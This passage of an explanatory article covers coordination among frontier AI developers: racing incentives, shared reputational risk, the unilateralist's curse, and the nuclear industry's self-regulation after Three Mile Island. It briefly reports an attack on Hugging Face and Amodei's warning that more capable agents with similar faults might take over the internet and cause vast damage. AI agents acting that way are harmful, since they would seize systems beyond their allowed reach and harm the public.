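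Publishing these figures could help developers keep an agreement on speed, which requires them to check each other's progress. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams usually take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. It would be safest to publish the figures alongside an enforceable agreement, though none existed by early December.

The companies' motives are also open to question. Karpf, writing about Amodei's September essay, objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader has more to gain from a slower race than a company trying to catch up does. But Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's plan, which suggests that rivals may also see an advantage in slowing down, although agreeing with an essay doesn't commit them to doing so.

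### Do developers share a reputation?

After an airline crash, some passengers switch to rivals and others fly less, so a careful airline may gain or lose. AI developers face the same uncertainty. A disaster at one company could send its customers to competitors, or it could frighten the public and bring strict new rules for every developer.

Suppose a disaster at any one of five developers would cost each of them $100 billion in lost sales and new regulation. One developer could spend $2 billion on a precaution that lowers its chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. The precaution would save the industry $5 billion on average, but only $1 billion of that would go to the developer paying for it, so that developer declines. The other four would save $4 billion between them, so they have good reason to pressure the careless developer or help pay for the precaution, but each would prefer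 to let the other three do so.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that one developer's accident can influence another developer. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident evidently worried a direct competitor, but we can't tell from this whether customers blamed the whole industry.

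More developers also mean more chances for an honest mistake. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one will release it is about 23 percent. Developers could correct each other before a release if they shared their safety findings.

#### The lesson of Three Mile Island

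The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania turned the public and regulators against the whole American nuclear industry, which showed companies how much they depended on each other's safety. Trout notes that Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Fear can also spread to other countries, and Trout adds that major nuclear accidents strengthened successful campaigns against nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland.

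American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island to inspect their plants. The institute gives each operator a report card and relies mainly on peer pressure among operators. It later gained financial influence through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to the institute's members and uses the inspections to set premiums. In one case, the institute passed damaging information about a plant owner to federal regulators to force out the owner's two top executives. Trout considers the institute an unusually successful example of an industry regulating itself.

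But protecting a shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners then pressed them to settle, which kept further evidence from the public. AI developers could be tempted to help hide a rival's problems too, since exposing them might make customers distrust all developers.

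Most nuclear operators were local monopolies in 1979, so they could show each other their plants without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete directly and guard their research. AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it can do what the nuclear institute does. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

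A strong regulator also backed the nuclear institute. Federal officials could revoke an operator's license if peer pressure failed, and the threat of stricter rules gave operators a reason to keep cooperating. Even so, operators did not start inspecting each other's plants until after Three Mile Island, although they had shared liability for accidents since 1975.
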